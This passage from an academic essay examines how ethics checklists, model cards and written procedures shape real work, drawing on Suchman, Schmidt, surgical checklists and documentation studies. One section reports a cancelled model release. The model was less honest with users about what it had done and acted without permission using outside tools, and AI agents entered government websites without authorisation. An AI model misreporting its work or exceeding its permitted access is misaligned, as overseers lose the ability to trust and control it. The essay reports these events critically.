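Fikes and Henderson took a different lesson from such cases than Suchman did. They proposed modelling office work on AI planning, with workers monitoring a plan and making a new one when an assumption fails. This was a flexible version of the planning model that Suchman later criticised. Fikes and Henderson thanked her for sharing transcripts and ideas and cited a 1979 internal report of the accounts study, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The papers do show that people who built planning programs could accept her description of office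 work without accepting her theory of action.

### A form that misses an untested group

In this invented example, a company has built a system that reads customers' written enquiries and forwards each to a department. Before launch, the team must complete a form with the question "Did you test performance across relevant groups?" and boxes for yes and no. The team has run the system on 12,000 test cases.

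| Customers | Test cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language speakers | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 11,400 | 399 | 3.5% |
| Total | 12,000 | 489 | 4.1% |

The system misdirects 15% of second-language speakers, more than four times the 3.5% rate for other customers. The overall error rate is still only 4.1% (0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 3.5%) because second-language speakers make up just 5% of the cases. If their error rate doubled to 30%, the overall rate would rise only to 4.8%.

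The team never sees the first two rows of the table. Its testing software breaks results down by age, so the team compares age groups. Second-language speakers are spread evenly across these groups, so each group has an error rate close to 4.1%. The team finds no difference and ticks yes. The next table shows this in the four columns Suchman used for her photocopier transcripts.

| Team's actions that the form cannot detect | Actions that it can detect | What the form displays | Design rationale |
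|---|---|---|---|
| The team discusses which groups matter and settles on age, which the software already handles | None | The question about relevant groups | To find out whether the system fails some customers |
| It compares the age groups and finds error rates of about 4.1% in each | None | No change | The team is looking for differences |
| Nobody separates the 600 cases from second-language speakers, although the test file records first language | None | No change | The team is looking for differences |
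| The team takes "relevant groups" to mean age groups | It ticks yes | The next question | The team has tested the groups that matter |
| The team takes the form's acceptance as a sign that testing by age was enough | It submits the form | "Complete" | A reviewer can rely on the answer |

The team acted in good faith, since age is a relevant group and they did test for it. But the reviewer sees only the tick, and may reasonably assume that the team tested every group likely to have trouble with a system that reads written English. Suchman called this kind of misunderstanding a garden path in her study of photocopier users.

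The accounts clerk could see that the tax did not fit the goods, but a reviewer who sees only a tick has nothing to check it against. It would help if the form required a list of the groups tested, with the number of cases and the error rate for each. The reviewer would then see that the team had tested only age groups and could ask about language, though somebody would still have to think of it. The list would move some of the team's work from the first column to the second, much as a sensor for more than one page would have helped the copier's users.

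### What practitioners have written

Real documentation contains the same kinds of thin answer. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. Between two interviews, they asked each participant to complete a datasheet for a data set they had recently worked with. The datasheet had 51 questions and came with a detailed example.

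Only one of the 11 datasheets they analysed had consistently detailed answers. One question asked whether older versions of the data would remain available and, if so, how. A data scientist answered "Yes". Five participants gave some form of no when asked whether there were tasks the data should not be used for. Others left questions blank or wrote that they were unsure. Several did not know how much detail to give, which had also troubled the students Garfinkel asked to write out what a conversation meant.

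Participants gave practical reasons for their brevity. "My job is to ship stuff," said one. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." They mostly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a data set, and connected the questions with responsible AI only when prompted. Those who worked with processed data also often did not know how others had collected it. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. The accounts clerk who phoned the supplier had a payment to settle, and the supplier wanted the money, whereas nobody was waiting for these datasheets.

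Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions in a Word document, although the questions' designers had meant teams to adapt them and build them into their normal tools. The study therefore offers little evidence about how teams answer a form when a launch depends on it. It is better evidence of what happens when nobody needs the result, because even volunteers who had a good example wrote very little.

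Counts of published model cards cover more cases in less detail. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The cards dated from October 2022 or earlier. They used an automated keyword search to determine which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | The 100 most downloaded models |
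|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers thus wrote most often about how they had trained a model and much less often about where it might fail. When they reported evaluations, they tended to give a single figure for the whole test set. Liang and colleagues warn that such figures can hide systematic errors for particular groups, as happens in the invented example.

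Software for building models had generated about 85% of the environmental sections, with wording that matched its template exactly. The emissions figures may well be correct, since a program can log energy use more reliably than a person. But the keyword method counts these sections even though their presence doesn't show that a developer considered the environment.

In the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models. The cards were late records, since someone other than the developers wrote them after people had begun using the models. They could still be useful and accurate if the writer had good sources, but in 40 minutes the writer could not supply results for tests that the developers had never run.

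### Completeness in 2025 and 2026

More recent counts show the same imbalance. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed 450,000 Hugging Face model cards from July 2024 and found that 14% reported any risks. Of those, 96% had risk text identical to text in an initial set of 2,672 cards. Copying can be reasonable when a developer makes a small change to someone else's model, because the two models probably share many faults. But it means the risk section usually contains nothing the developer learned from testing the new version.

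Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked 100 cards and rated the depth of each section. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though often superficially. *RiskRAG* found risk sections in a far smaller share of cards, but the two studies sampled different cards and counted different things, so the difference does not show that documentation improved. A larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), examined machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. Required fields were almost always present, while fields for AI-specific transparency were weak or absent. Requiring a field might therefore improve documentation, since it evidently gets the field filled in, but a filled field may still mislead, as the team that tested only by age shows.

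Even model cards that ought to be among the best often lack the results that would reveal an uneven error rate. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer chose 48 cards of popular models, each with at least 1,000 words of description, and sorted their contents under the headings of the original model card template. Fourteen cards had no results broken down by a single factor, such as age or language, and 44 had none for combinations of factors, such as older second-language speakers.

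Developers' explanations help to interpret the blanks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who document generative AI models on open platforms. One said he would choose to evaluate "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". He considered bias and toxicity too hard because their meaning varies between cultures. Another did not report on bias because the training data were public and he supposed someone else might be checking them. Two developers from teams that had put real effort into their ethics sections said they had never received useful feedback on them. A developer at a start-up thought measuring bias or false statements was technically possible, but his company had decided to work on efficiency first.

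A blank section can result from uncertainty, a belief that the task belongs to someone else, or a commercial choice. The sample was small and included only people willing to talk about documentation, so it cannot show how common each reason is. Support made a difference in some teams. For example, one developer's company had an ethics team that tried to provoke the model into offensive output and helped write the section on risks.

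### When a language model drafts the record

If writing is the obstacle, a language model can do much of it. Toma and colleagues also built a program that drafts a model card from the files and papers that accompany a model. They tested it on the same 48 models and used other language models to check whether the cited files supported each section. These checks found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%) and typically one faulty section in each of the others.

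The program sometimes found information that developers had left out. For example, the section on how they had prepared their evaluation data was empty in 36 of the original cards but in only 20 of the generated ones. This was close to the clerk's work, since the program filled a gap in one document from others. The section on combinations of factors was empty in 44 of the original cards and still empty in 41 of the generated ones. Most of the missing tests were probably not in the files either.

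About 23% of the errors were claims that went beyond the sources. In one case, the program inferred from a model's name that the model specialised in a language. Toma and colleagues describe this as a tendency to fill in missing details with plausible statements. Such a statement can be worse than a blank, because a reviewer can see from a blank what to ask about.

The standard of correctness is also narrow. The judges compared each card with the developers' own files, so a card could pass while repeating a false claim from the developers' paper. In the invented example, a language model that read only the team's age results could write an accurate and fluent paragraph about fairness between age groups, but the reviewer would learn nothing about differences by first language. An AI agent with access to the test file could carry out the missing test by breaking down the errors by every column,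 including first language. The team would then have to decide what to do about a 15% error rate.

Rao and colleagues' program uses language models to suggest a model's risks, based on other developers' model cards and reports of past AI incidents. In one trial, 50 developers had to argue for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the generated report to a standard model card. In a second trial with developers, designers and media professionals, the reports led people to choose between models more cautiously. A generated report can therefore help someone choose a model, but it does not record what the model's developers tested, so a company that filed it as proof of testing would be misusing it.

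### Late, misleading or empty

The accounts study suggests that lateness alone is a poor reason to be suspicious of a form completed after a launch. Suppose the team in the example had tested the system with second-language speakers, corrected it, and completed the form a week after the launch. That record would have been honest, whereas the form the team completed on time in the version above gave a misleading answer, though nobody meant to mislead.

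Lateness matters more for some records than for others. The accounts office needed a complete file for future auditors, and before paying it had established that it owed the money. A fairness form should affect the decision to launch, so completing it late is harmless only if the testing was done before that decision. Readers also need a public model card at the time of release. In spring 2025, Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without one. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Fortune quoted a governance expert who called the six-page card that followed "meager", and reported that a longer report appeared only in late June. The card may still be an honest record of testing done before release, and dated test results could confirm this. But anyone deciding whether to use the preview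 in its first two weeks had to do so without the card.

An organisation can also produce records that have little to do with its work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this decoupling in a 1977 article. Organisations adopt formal policies partly because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them to, and their approval helps organisations survive. The policies may conflict with efficient daily work, so organisations keep the two apart. They avoid inspecting the work closely, because that would expose the difference, and rely on everyone's good faith. In the example, the company would require a completed form for every launch and report the number of forms to its board, but nobody would read the answers and no launch would depend on them.

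Decoupling can occur even when every team answers truthfully and managers sincerely believe that the forms work. "Ethics washing" is a stronger charge, because it concerns the company's motives. Tang and colleagues mention the related term "open washing", for claims of openness that obscure a lack of real transparency. A critic who alleges either kind of washing needs evidence of what people in the company knew and intended, which a thin document cannot provide.

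Other evidence can help to tell the cases apart.

| Evidence | Honest record completed late | Record that misleads without intent | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated test results | They predate the launch and cover the groups in question | They predate the launch but cover the wrong groups | They may or may not exist, and nobody asks for them |
| The team's explanation of its answer | It matches the test results | It is sincere but narrower than the reviewer assumed | The team needed a tick in order to launch |
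| A repeat of the test by someone else | It confirms the answer | It reveals the neglected group | It rarely takes place |
| Decisions across many projects | Some launches change because of the tests | Some launches change once a reviewer notices the problem | Launches go ahead whatever the forms contain |

The first three rows concern a single record, but decoupling is a pattern across an organisation, so it takes many records to establish. A team can write an honest form in a company that ignores all its forms, and one careless form does not show that a company's whole procedure is for display.

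Counts of model cards can't explain why a limitations section is empty. It could be that nobody ran a test, that someone ran one and never wrote it up, or that a manager preferred not to publish the result. Interviews can provide better evidence of the reason. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. This is evidence of deliberate omission, although it concerns one person's model card and not a company's policy.

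Changes over time can also narrow the possible explanations for a missing disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Reversals by individual companies are easier to interpret. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. It probably still knows how to produce these figures, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Competition or a change of priorities could account for the omission as easily as a wish to deceive.

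The most direct way to check a single answer is to repeat the test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and the results of independent deployments. Such a gap shows that a record is unreliable but not why, since a provider may have tested honestly on data unlike its users' data. How people respond to the discrepancy often reveals more. If a reviewer in the example finds the 15% error rate and the team corrects both the system and the form, the original tick was probably a mistake. If the company learns of the error rate, launches anyway and leaves the tick in place, the record is now false, even if the team was sincere when it first made it.

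## When a written procedure does direct the work

Before take-off, an airline crew works through a printed checklist in a fixed order, and each item settles what the crew does next. Suchman held that plans do not in any strong sense determine what people do, so procedures like this are hard cases for her account. These cases also matter for ethics tools, because people who write checklists for AI teams often hope their checklists will work as cockpit checklists do.

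Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, cognitive scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the kind of theory Suchman had attacked. Kjeld Schmidt, who studied cooperative work at the Technical University of Denmark, accepted much of her view of plans but thought she had based it on the wrong cases.

### Whether situated action is symbol processing

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) replied to several writers, including Suchman, who doubted that intelligent behaviour consists of processing symbols. They define a symbol as any pattern in a computer or brain that stands for something and that the system can compare with other patterns. A physical symbol system turns sensory input into symbols, stores and changes them, and turns some into movement. The symbols need not be words, and a person need not be aware of them.

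Vera and Simon give the example of an experienced driver who follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, which looks like action without any plan. They describe it with a rule: if the road curves to the left, turn to the left. The rule is short because it leaves most of the processing to the visual system, which recognises a changing pattern of light as a left-hand curve, and the motor system, which converts "turn to the left" into muscle movements. Practice has made both processes automatic, so the driver notices neither. In Vera and Simon's view, advocates of situated action had mistaken this lack of awareness for a lack of symbols. Even Pengi, a game-playing program that those advocates admired, used internal markers to keep track of nearby objects.

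Vera and Simon thought that Suchman's idea of a plan was too narrow. Most human plans, they argued, are strategies, in which each step depends on information about the situation at the time. A chess master who looks several moves ahead uses the analysis to choose only the next move, and analyses again once the opponent has replied. Suchman had written that when canoeing through rapids "you effectively abandon the plan". Vera and Simon answered that anyone likely to have to do that would be foolish to set out. A good plan for running rapids, they argued, includes a rough route and ways of returning to it after avoiding a rock, and it reduces the number of emergencies in which the canoeist has to improvise.

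They are right about canoeing, and Suchman could accept their point with little change to her argument. They concede in a footnote that she accepted that a plan can set the starting conditions. But they also say that the whole school considers planning irrelevant to everyday activity, a claim she did not make.

Suchman (1993) replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. The dispute rests on a distinction from her 1985 report between modelling action and modelling how people talk about it. A model of the DNA molecule is meant to have the same structure as the molecule. Strictly speaking, then, a planning model of action implies that action itself has the structure of a plan, with goals, preconditions and consequences arranged in a hierarchy. Suchman thought that the plans cognitive scientists wrote modelled only our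 vocabulary for describing action. If she was right, a program that steers like a driver shows that its rules are one possible description of driving, but not whether drivers work that way. Clancey (1993) also replied, in *Situated Action*, and rejected the idea that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people write and read.

Vera and Simon define a strategy so broadly that almost any orderly response to circumstances would count as carrying one out. It is hard to say what observation could contradict their definition.

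The dispute matters less for written procedures, because a company's launch rule exists on paper whatever goes on in an engineer's head. A rule such as "if the error rates differ by more than five percentage points, do not launch" is as simple as the driver's, but the hard part is establishing whether its condition holds. Drivers have years of practice in recognising a bend, whereas a product team may be measuring a difference between groups for the first time, and its members may disagree about the result.

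### Schmidt's objections to the evidence

By the late 1990s, many designers of software for cooperative work had accepted Suchman's view and were reluctant to build systems that regulated people's work. In *Of maps and scripts*, Schmidt (1999) argued that the evidence for this caution was weaker than they supposed. He wanted to establish where her approach applied, and said his repeated disagreements with her reflected his debt to her work.

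Schmidt thought that critics of procedures took them more literally than workers do. A researcher compares a procedure with what people actually do, finds that it leaves out a great deal, and concludes that it is unrealistic. That follows only if somebody expected the procedure to be complete. Louis Bucciarelli, for example, who had spent years among engineers designing solar panels, thought their milestone charts gave an "illusion of definiteness" because they showed each task with a clear beginning and end. Schmidt asked whom the charts had misled, and whether anyone had reprimanded an engineer for treating a deadline as flexible. Bucciarelli reported no such case, so the conflict between chart and practice may have existed only for the researcher.

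This is a good reason to find out what a team and its reviewers think a checklist item requires before accusing the team of ignoring it. The objection is weaker when people outside the group also read the document. Engineers who work together know how strict a deadline is, but a customer reading a model card doesn't know what its writers left unsaid.

Schmidt's second complaint was that researchers had generalised from breakdowns to routine work. His main example was Suchman's study of an accounts office, where a purchase order was missing and the staff faced a situation the procedure was not designed for. Readers still drew a general lesson from the study. In a review of Suchman's book, Philip Agre wrote that office procedures gave workers a standard for judging the result but did not specify how to do the work. Schmidt replied that the published data could not support this, because the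 study did not examine routine cases. When the order, the delivery record and the invoice all agree, the procedure may well determine what the clerk does next.

He also warned against generalising from small groups to large ones. Bucciarelli's engineers worked largely face to face and could renegotiate a schedule as needed. Frank Dubinskas, who had studied the car industry, did not expect the same flexibility there because it had far more people and components to coordinate. People who can ask each other questions may be able to work without consulting a chart, but this becomes harder as a project grows.

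### Eleven programmers and a bug report form

Schmidt's evidence for this came from Foss Electric, a Danish company that made instruments for testing agricultural products. Its S4000 project was to build an instrument for raw milk that combined functions previously spread over several machines, and it was the company's first to include a personal computer. Foss's programmers had previously worked alone or occasionally in pairs. For the S4000, eleven of them had to write one integrated system, which eventually reached about 200,000 lines of code.

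They began with the methods that suit a small group, such as shared offices and design meetings. These soon proved insufficient. The programmers felt that they did not know what state the project was in, and at the height of the crisis they almost gave up their goals for the software. They then introduced several procedures of their own, including a paper form for reporting bugs:

1. Anyone who found a fault while testing started a form, describing the problem and suggesting a cause.
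2. Three designers decided which part of the software was probably responsible, rated the fault's severity and set a date for correcting it.
3. They passed the form to the designer of that part, who had to correct the fault.
4. That designer reported back to the colleague responsible for verifying the software's parts and fitting them together.

Copies of the bug reports went into a binder that everyone could consult. A designer who received a form knew that the bug was now his or her job and could see from others' notes how far the work had got. Someone who filled in a bug report could therefore expect a colleague to act on it. Heger and colleagues' volunteers had no such expectation, since nobody was waiting for their datasheets.

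The form's separate effect is unknown, because this is one project without a comparison group and the programmers introduced the form along with other measures. According to Schmidt, the measures together eased the crisis. The case is more convincing about why the programmers introduced a formal procedure. They did so because informal coordination had failed, not to satisfy an auditor or a regulator. Decoupling cannot explain that, and neither can the idea that procedures mainly help people account for their work afterwards.

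### Maps and scripts

Suchman compared a plan to a map, which helps travellers find their way but does not control their movements. Schmidt accepted this for some procedures and called others scripts. A script gives people the next step, or a short list of permitted steps, at critical points because someone has worked out in advance how the tasks depend on each other. The cockpit checklist is a simple script, since its writers chose the safety-critical tasks and their order.

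His more detailed example is a system of cards, or *kanban*, at a manufacturer called Repro Equipment. Each container of parts carried a card showing the part number and batch size. When workers further down the line had used the parts, they sent the card back to the operator who made them, as an order for another batch. Nobody could make a part without a card. On ordinary days operators made what the card specified without reconsidering the order. If they had reconsidered every order, they would have lost the benefit of the system, which spared them from working out thousands of dependencies between parts.

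The system could not cope with large swings in demand, and Repro's orders varied widely. Using up the last batch of a rarely needed part triggered an order for more, even if nobody would want the part for months. So a forklift driver who had heard about a rush order might keep the reorder card in his back pocket for a while. Others ordered parts early or changed the size of a batch. When the managers found out, they approved enthusiastically. The chief executive said that without these workers "we'd have gone bust a long time ago".

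Schmidt describes the driver as modifying the script, because the normal rules applied again once he put the card back. A defender of Suchman could reply that the driver was using local news to judge whether the card made sense that day, which is situated action. Both descriptions fit, and the case supports a compromise. The card usually specified exactly what an operator should make, which contradicts Suchman's general claim that plans orient people rather than specify what they do. But the case supports her view that a procedure does not cause action the way a program runs a computer, because people can still decide that the procedure does not fit.

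Schmidt therefore accepts most of Suchman's account. He agrees that no procedure can describe an action completely, that vagueness is often useful, and that every procedure will eventually fail to cover some situation. But he rejects the assumption that all procedures are maps. The same document can also change roles, as the accounts procedure probably did when the purchase order went missing and the clerk could use the procedure only as a guide.

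### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Schmidt's cases show procedures directing work but include few measurements of the results. Far better measurements exist for surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks that it has given antibiotics in time.

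*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the first trial of the surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered nearly every hospital that performed surgery in the province.

| | First trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
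| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Reason for adoption | The hospitals joined a study, and local teams introduced the checklist with lectures and guidance | The province required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist |
| Comparison | Patients before and after adoption | Operations in the three months before and after adoption |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
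| Death rate | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

In the first trial the death rate fell by almost half. In Ontario it barely changed, and the small fall could easily have been due to chance. The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the first trial's. The same proportional fall would have brought Ontario's death rate down to about 0.38%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death had changed by somewhere between a 20% fall and a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving.

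One explanation is that the first trial overstated the effect. It had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. The result was also based on fewer than a hundred deaths. At the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals resemble these four much more than the poorer ones, so they probably had less room to improve.

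The physician Lucian Leape offered another explanation in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but Leape doubted that their teams had done so, and thought three months was too short to learn to use it well. If he is right, the study measured the effect of requiring hospitals to report that they used a checklist. Even in the first trial, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

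A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) helps to choose between these explanations. It introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, with those still waiting as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, while the fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, could have been chance. A checklist can therefore probably improve surgery when teams use it properly, though probably by less than the first trial suggested. The result also makes it plausible that poor use partly explains what happened in Ontario. A company that requires every team to submit a fairness form is in much the same position as the province, because it can count the forms but does not know what happened before people signed them.

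### Experiments with ethics documents

Researchers have run much smaller experiments on documents for software developers. In a 2018 experiment, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested 63 students and 105 professional developers, and showed only some of them the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. They reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* that reading the code made virtually no difference to people's decisions.

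With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and many participants may already have known most of what the code contains. In Schmidt's terms, the code is at best a map, because it sets out broad duties without specifying when a developer must act. The experiment therefore does not show what effect a script would have had.

Karen Boyd (2021) found a more encouraging result for a different document, the datasheet, in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. Boyd gave 23 participants a machine learning problem and a data set chosen for its ethical flaws, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven also had a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the participants without one.

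The datasheet may have had a different effect from the code because it was more timely and relevant, describing data that participants were about to use. They also only had to read it, while Heger and colleagues' volunteers had to write one for other people. But the sample was small, and noticing a problem does not mean refusing to use the data. Rao and colleagues' 2025 trials of machine-generated risk reports came closer to measuring decisions, because participants who read the reports chose between models more cautiously. All three studies used set tasks, so none of them tested a document's effect under the pressure of a real launch date.

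### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI appears to have kept to a standard even though a launch was close. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it dropped the plan after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

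Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Jain said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer instead.

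OpenAI has not said publicly whether the bar was a set of numerical limits or a judgement by senior staff, whether anyone had written it down before the results came in, or who made the final decision. The tests were also changing at about that time. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of its safety report on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. There may be an ordinary reason for this, but outsiders cannot tell which versions GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, or whether it would have passed the older ones.

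Events outside the tests could also have influenced the decision. In the previous week OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. OpenAI therefore had reasons to cancel a doubtful release whether or not a written standard required it. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a model that only just passes. This one case is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch over test results, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

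OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is easier to follow from outside because it involved a published category. The company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for the most serious risks, includes a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out in August that the model had reached this level, so it expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating when the company released the model on 3 September, and described stronger protections against harmful use. A possible rating led to particular steps, much as the arrival of a card did at Repro Equipment, although these steps made the release safer rather than preventing it.

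When OpenAI paused training, it had not yet finished its rule for when training may continue. The following week, on the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue certain large training runs. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework.

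### What makes a procedure work as a script

According to Schmidt, a procedure can work as a script when someone can identify and analyse the dependencies between tasks in advance. The cases suggest four more practical conditions, though no study has tested them together.

| Procedure | Recognisable trigger | Checkable step | Person who can stop the work | Need that workers feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
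| Card system at Repro | A card comes back | The right number of parts is in the container | An operator can hold back a card | Parts must arrive when the next station needs them |
| Bug report form at Foss | Someone finds a fault | A colleague verifies the correction | The colleague who verifies it can send it back | The programmers had lost track of the project |
| Surgical checklist | Three fixed points in an operation | Staff have given the antibiotics | A member of the team can object before the incision | Probably varies between hospitals |
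| ACM code in the experiment | None | None | Nobody | None that came from the task |
| OpenAI's standard for GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Alignment tests, with limits that are not public | Someone did, but outsiders do not know who | Researchers raised the concerns themselves |

A recognisable trigger saves people from having to decide whether it is time to act. The phrase "before the model goes to the release manager" provides one, but "consider fairness throughout development" doesn't, so a busy team can always postpone it. A second person must be able to verify the step that follows, which tempts people to choose steps because they are easy to verify. For example, anyone can confirm that a team compared age groups, even if age was the wrong thing to compare.

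The third condition separates a script from a reminder. A surgical team that finds nobody has given the antibiotics can still delay the incision. But if nobody in a company can delay a launch, a failed fairness test produces only a note in a file. The person with this power need not use it often. At Repro, for example, the operators mostly made what the cards ordered.

Workers' own sense of need is the hardest of the four to create from outside. Foss's programmers wrote their own form because they could no longer manage without it. Ontario could require hospitals to report using a checklist, but it could not make a surgical team believe that the checklist would catch a mistake. Direct experience may be more persuasive than an instruction. If a team has had to withdraw a product because of a fault that a test would have revealed, it has a reason to run the test next time.

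Even a procedure that meets all four conditions covers only what its writers foresaw. The people who set up a card system know which parts go into a cabinet, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system can treat people unfairly. If a company knows that its system tends to misdirect second-language speakers, it can write a script that requires every team to test for this before launch. But someone first has to discover the problem by looking at the errors without knowing what they will find.

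## Articulation work: fitting a general ethics tool to one team

Suppose the company that built the enquiry-routing system adopts a general fairness checklist. One item is to test the system with a wide range of people and compare the results for each relevant group. Before the team can do this, someone has to find out whether the test file records customers' first language, and whether the privacy department will let the team use it. Another manager has to agree to lend an analyst for a few days to make the comparison, and the release meeting has to wait for the results. None of these jobs is on the checklist. They are articulation work, the often unrecorded work of fitting tasks, people and tools together so that the main work, here the testing, can proceed.

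### What articulation work includes

"Articulation" here means joining parts, as in an articulated lorry. The sociologist Anselm Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, used the example of a mountaineering expedition. To avoid accidents, the climbers have to survey the route and the climate, find suitable gloves, recruit people who can climb ice or read the local weather, and rearrange everyone's duties when conditions change. These tasks depend on one another, and putting them together is articulation work. Strauss distinguished it from a broader articulation process, which also covers finding money and staff, dividing up the labour and supervising it. People keep that process going by persuading, teaching, negotiating and sometimes threatening.

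Some people, such as project coordinators, have articulation work in their job description, while others do it although nobody has assigned it to them. Strauss mentions secretaries on research projects, whose colleagues find them invaluable but rarely give them credit.

In 1986, Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star put more emphasis on the unexpected. They used "articulation work" to mean getting a job back on track when something happens that the plan did not allow for. This is close to Suchman's account, since somebody has to fill in what a plan leaves open, and people who share a job have to agree on how.

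Articulation work often goes together with customisation, workarounds and compliance, but it differs from each of them.

| Activity | Meaning | Example from the routing team |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation work | Fitting tasks, people and tools together | An engineer persuades another manager to lend an analyst before the launch |
| Customisation | Changing the tool itself | The team replaces "relevant group" with "age band and first language" |
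| Workaround | Getting past an obstacle in a way the procedure does not provide for | The test file lacks first language, so the team uses the language setting of each customer's browser |
| Compliance | Meeting a requirement and being able to show it | The product manager submits the completed form by the deadline |

Customising a checklist usually takes some articulation work, because people have to meet and agree on the changes. But a manager can also delete half the items in an afternoon without consulting anyone. Complying with the checklist may take almost no articulation work, for example when a team ticks an item using a figure it already had. A company can count its completed forms and compare versions of its checklist, but neither records the engineer's conversations with the other manager. Whoever schedules the introduction of a new tool can therefore easily leave no time for them.

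A general tool creates articulation work because its writers don't know the team's system or the team's colleagues. They have to write "relevant groups" rather than a specific category such as "first language", because for a face recognition system the important difference might be skin tone. In a 2024 study of how practitioners adapt a checklist, Madaio and colleagues point out that toolmakers often tell users to customise a tool without saying how, or who should do it. The Deon checklist does have templates for customisation, but changing them requires some skill with GitHub, a code-sharing website, or with typed commands. Madaio and colleagues also expect the burden to grow as more teams build on general-purpose AI models from other companies. These teams have to work out the risks in their own setting, often without knowing what data went into the model.

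### A checklist that practitioners helped to write

Asking a tool's future users what would fit can reduce the work of fitting it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) consulted 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. The practitioners worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen were product or programme managers, 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the rest included designers, software engineers and researchers.

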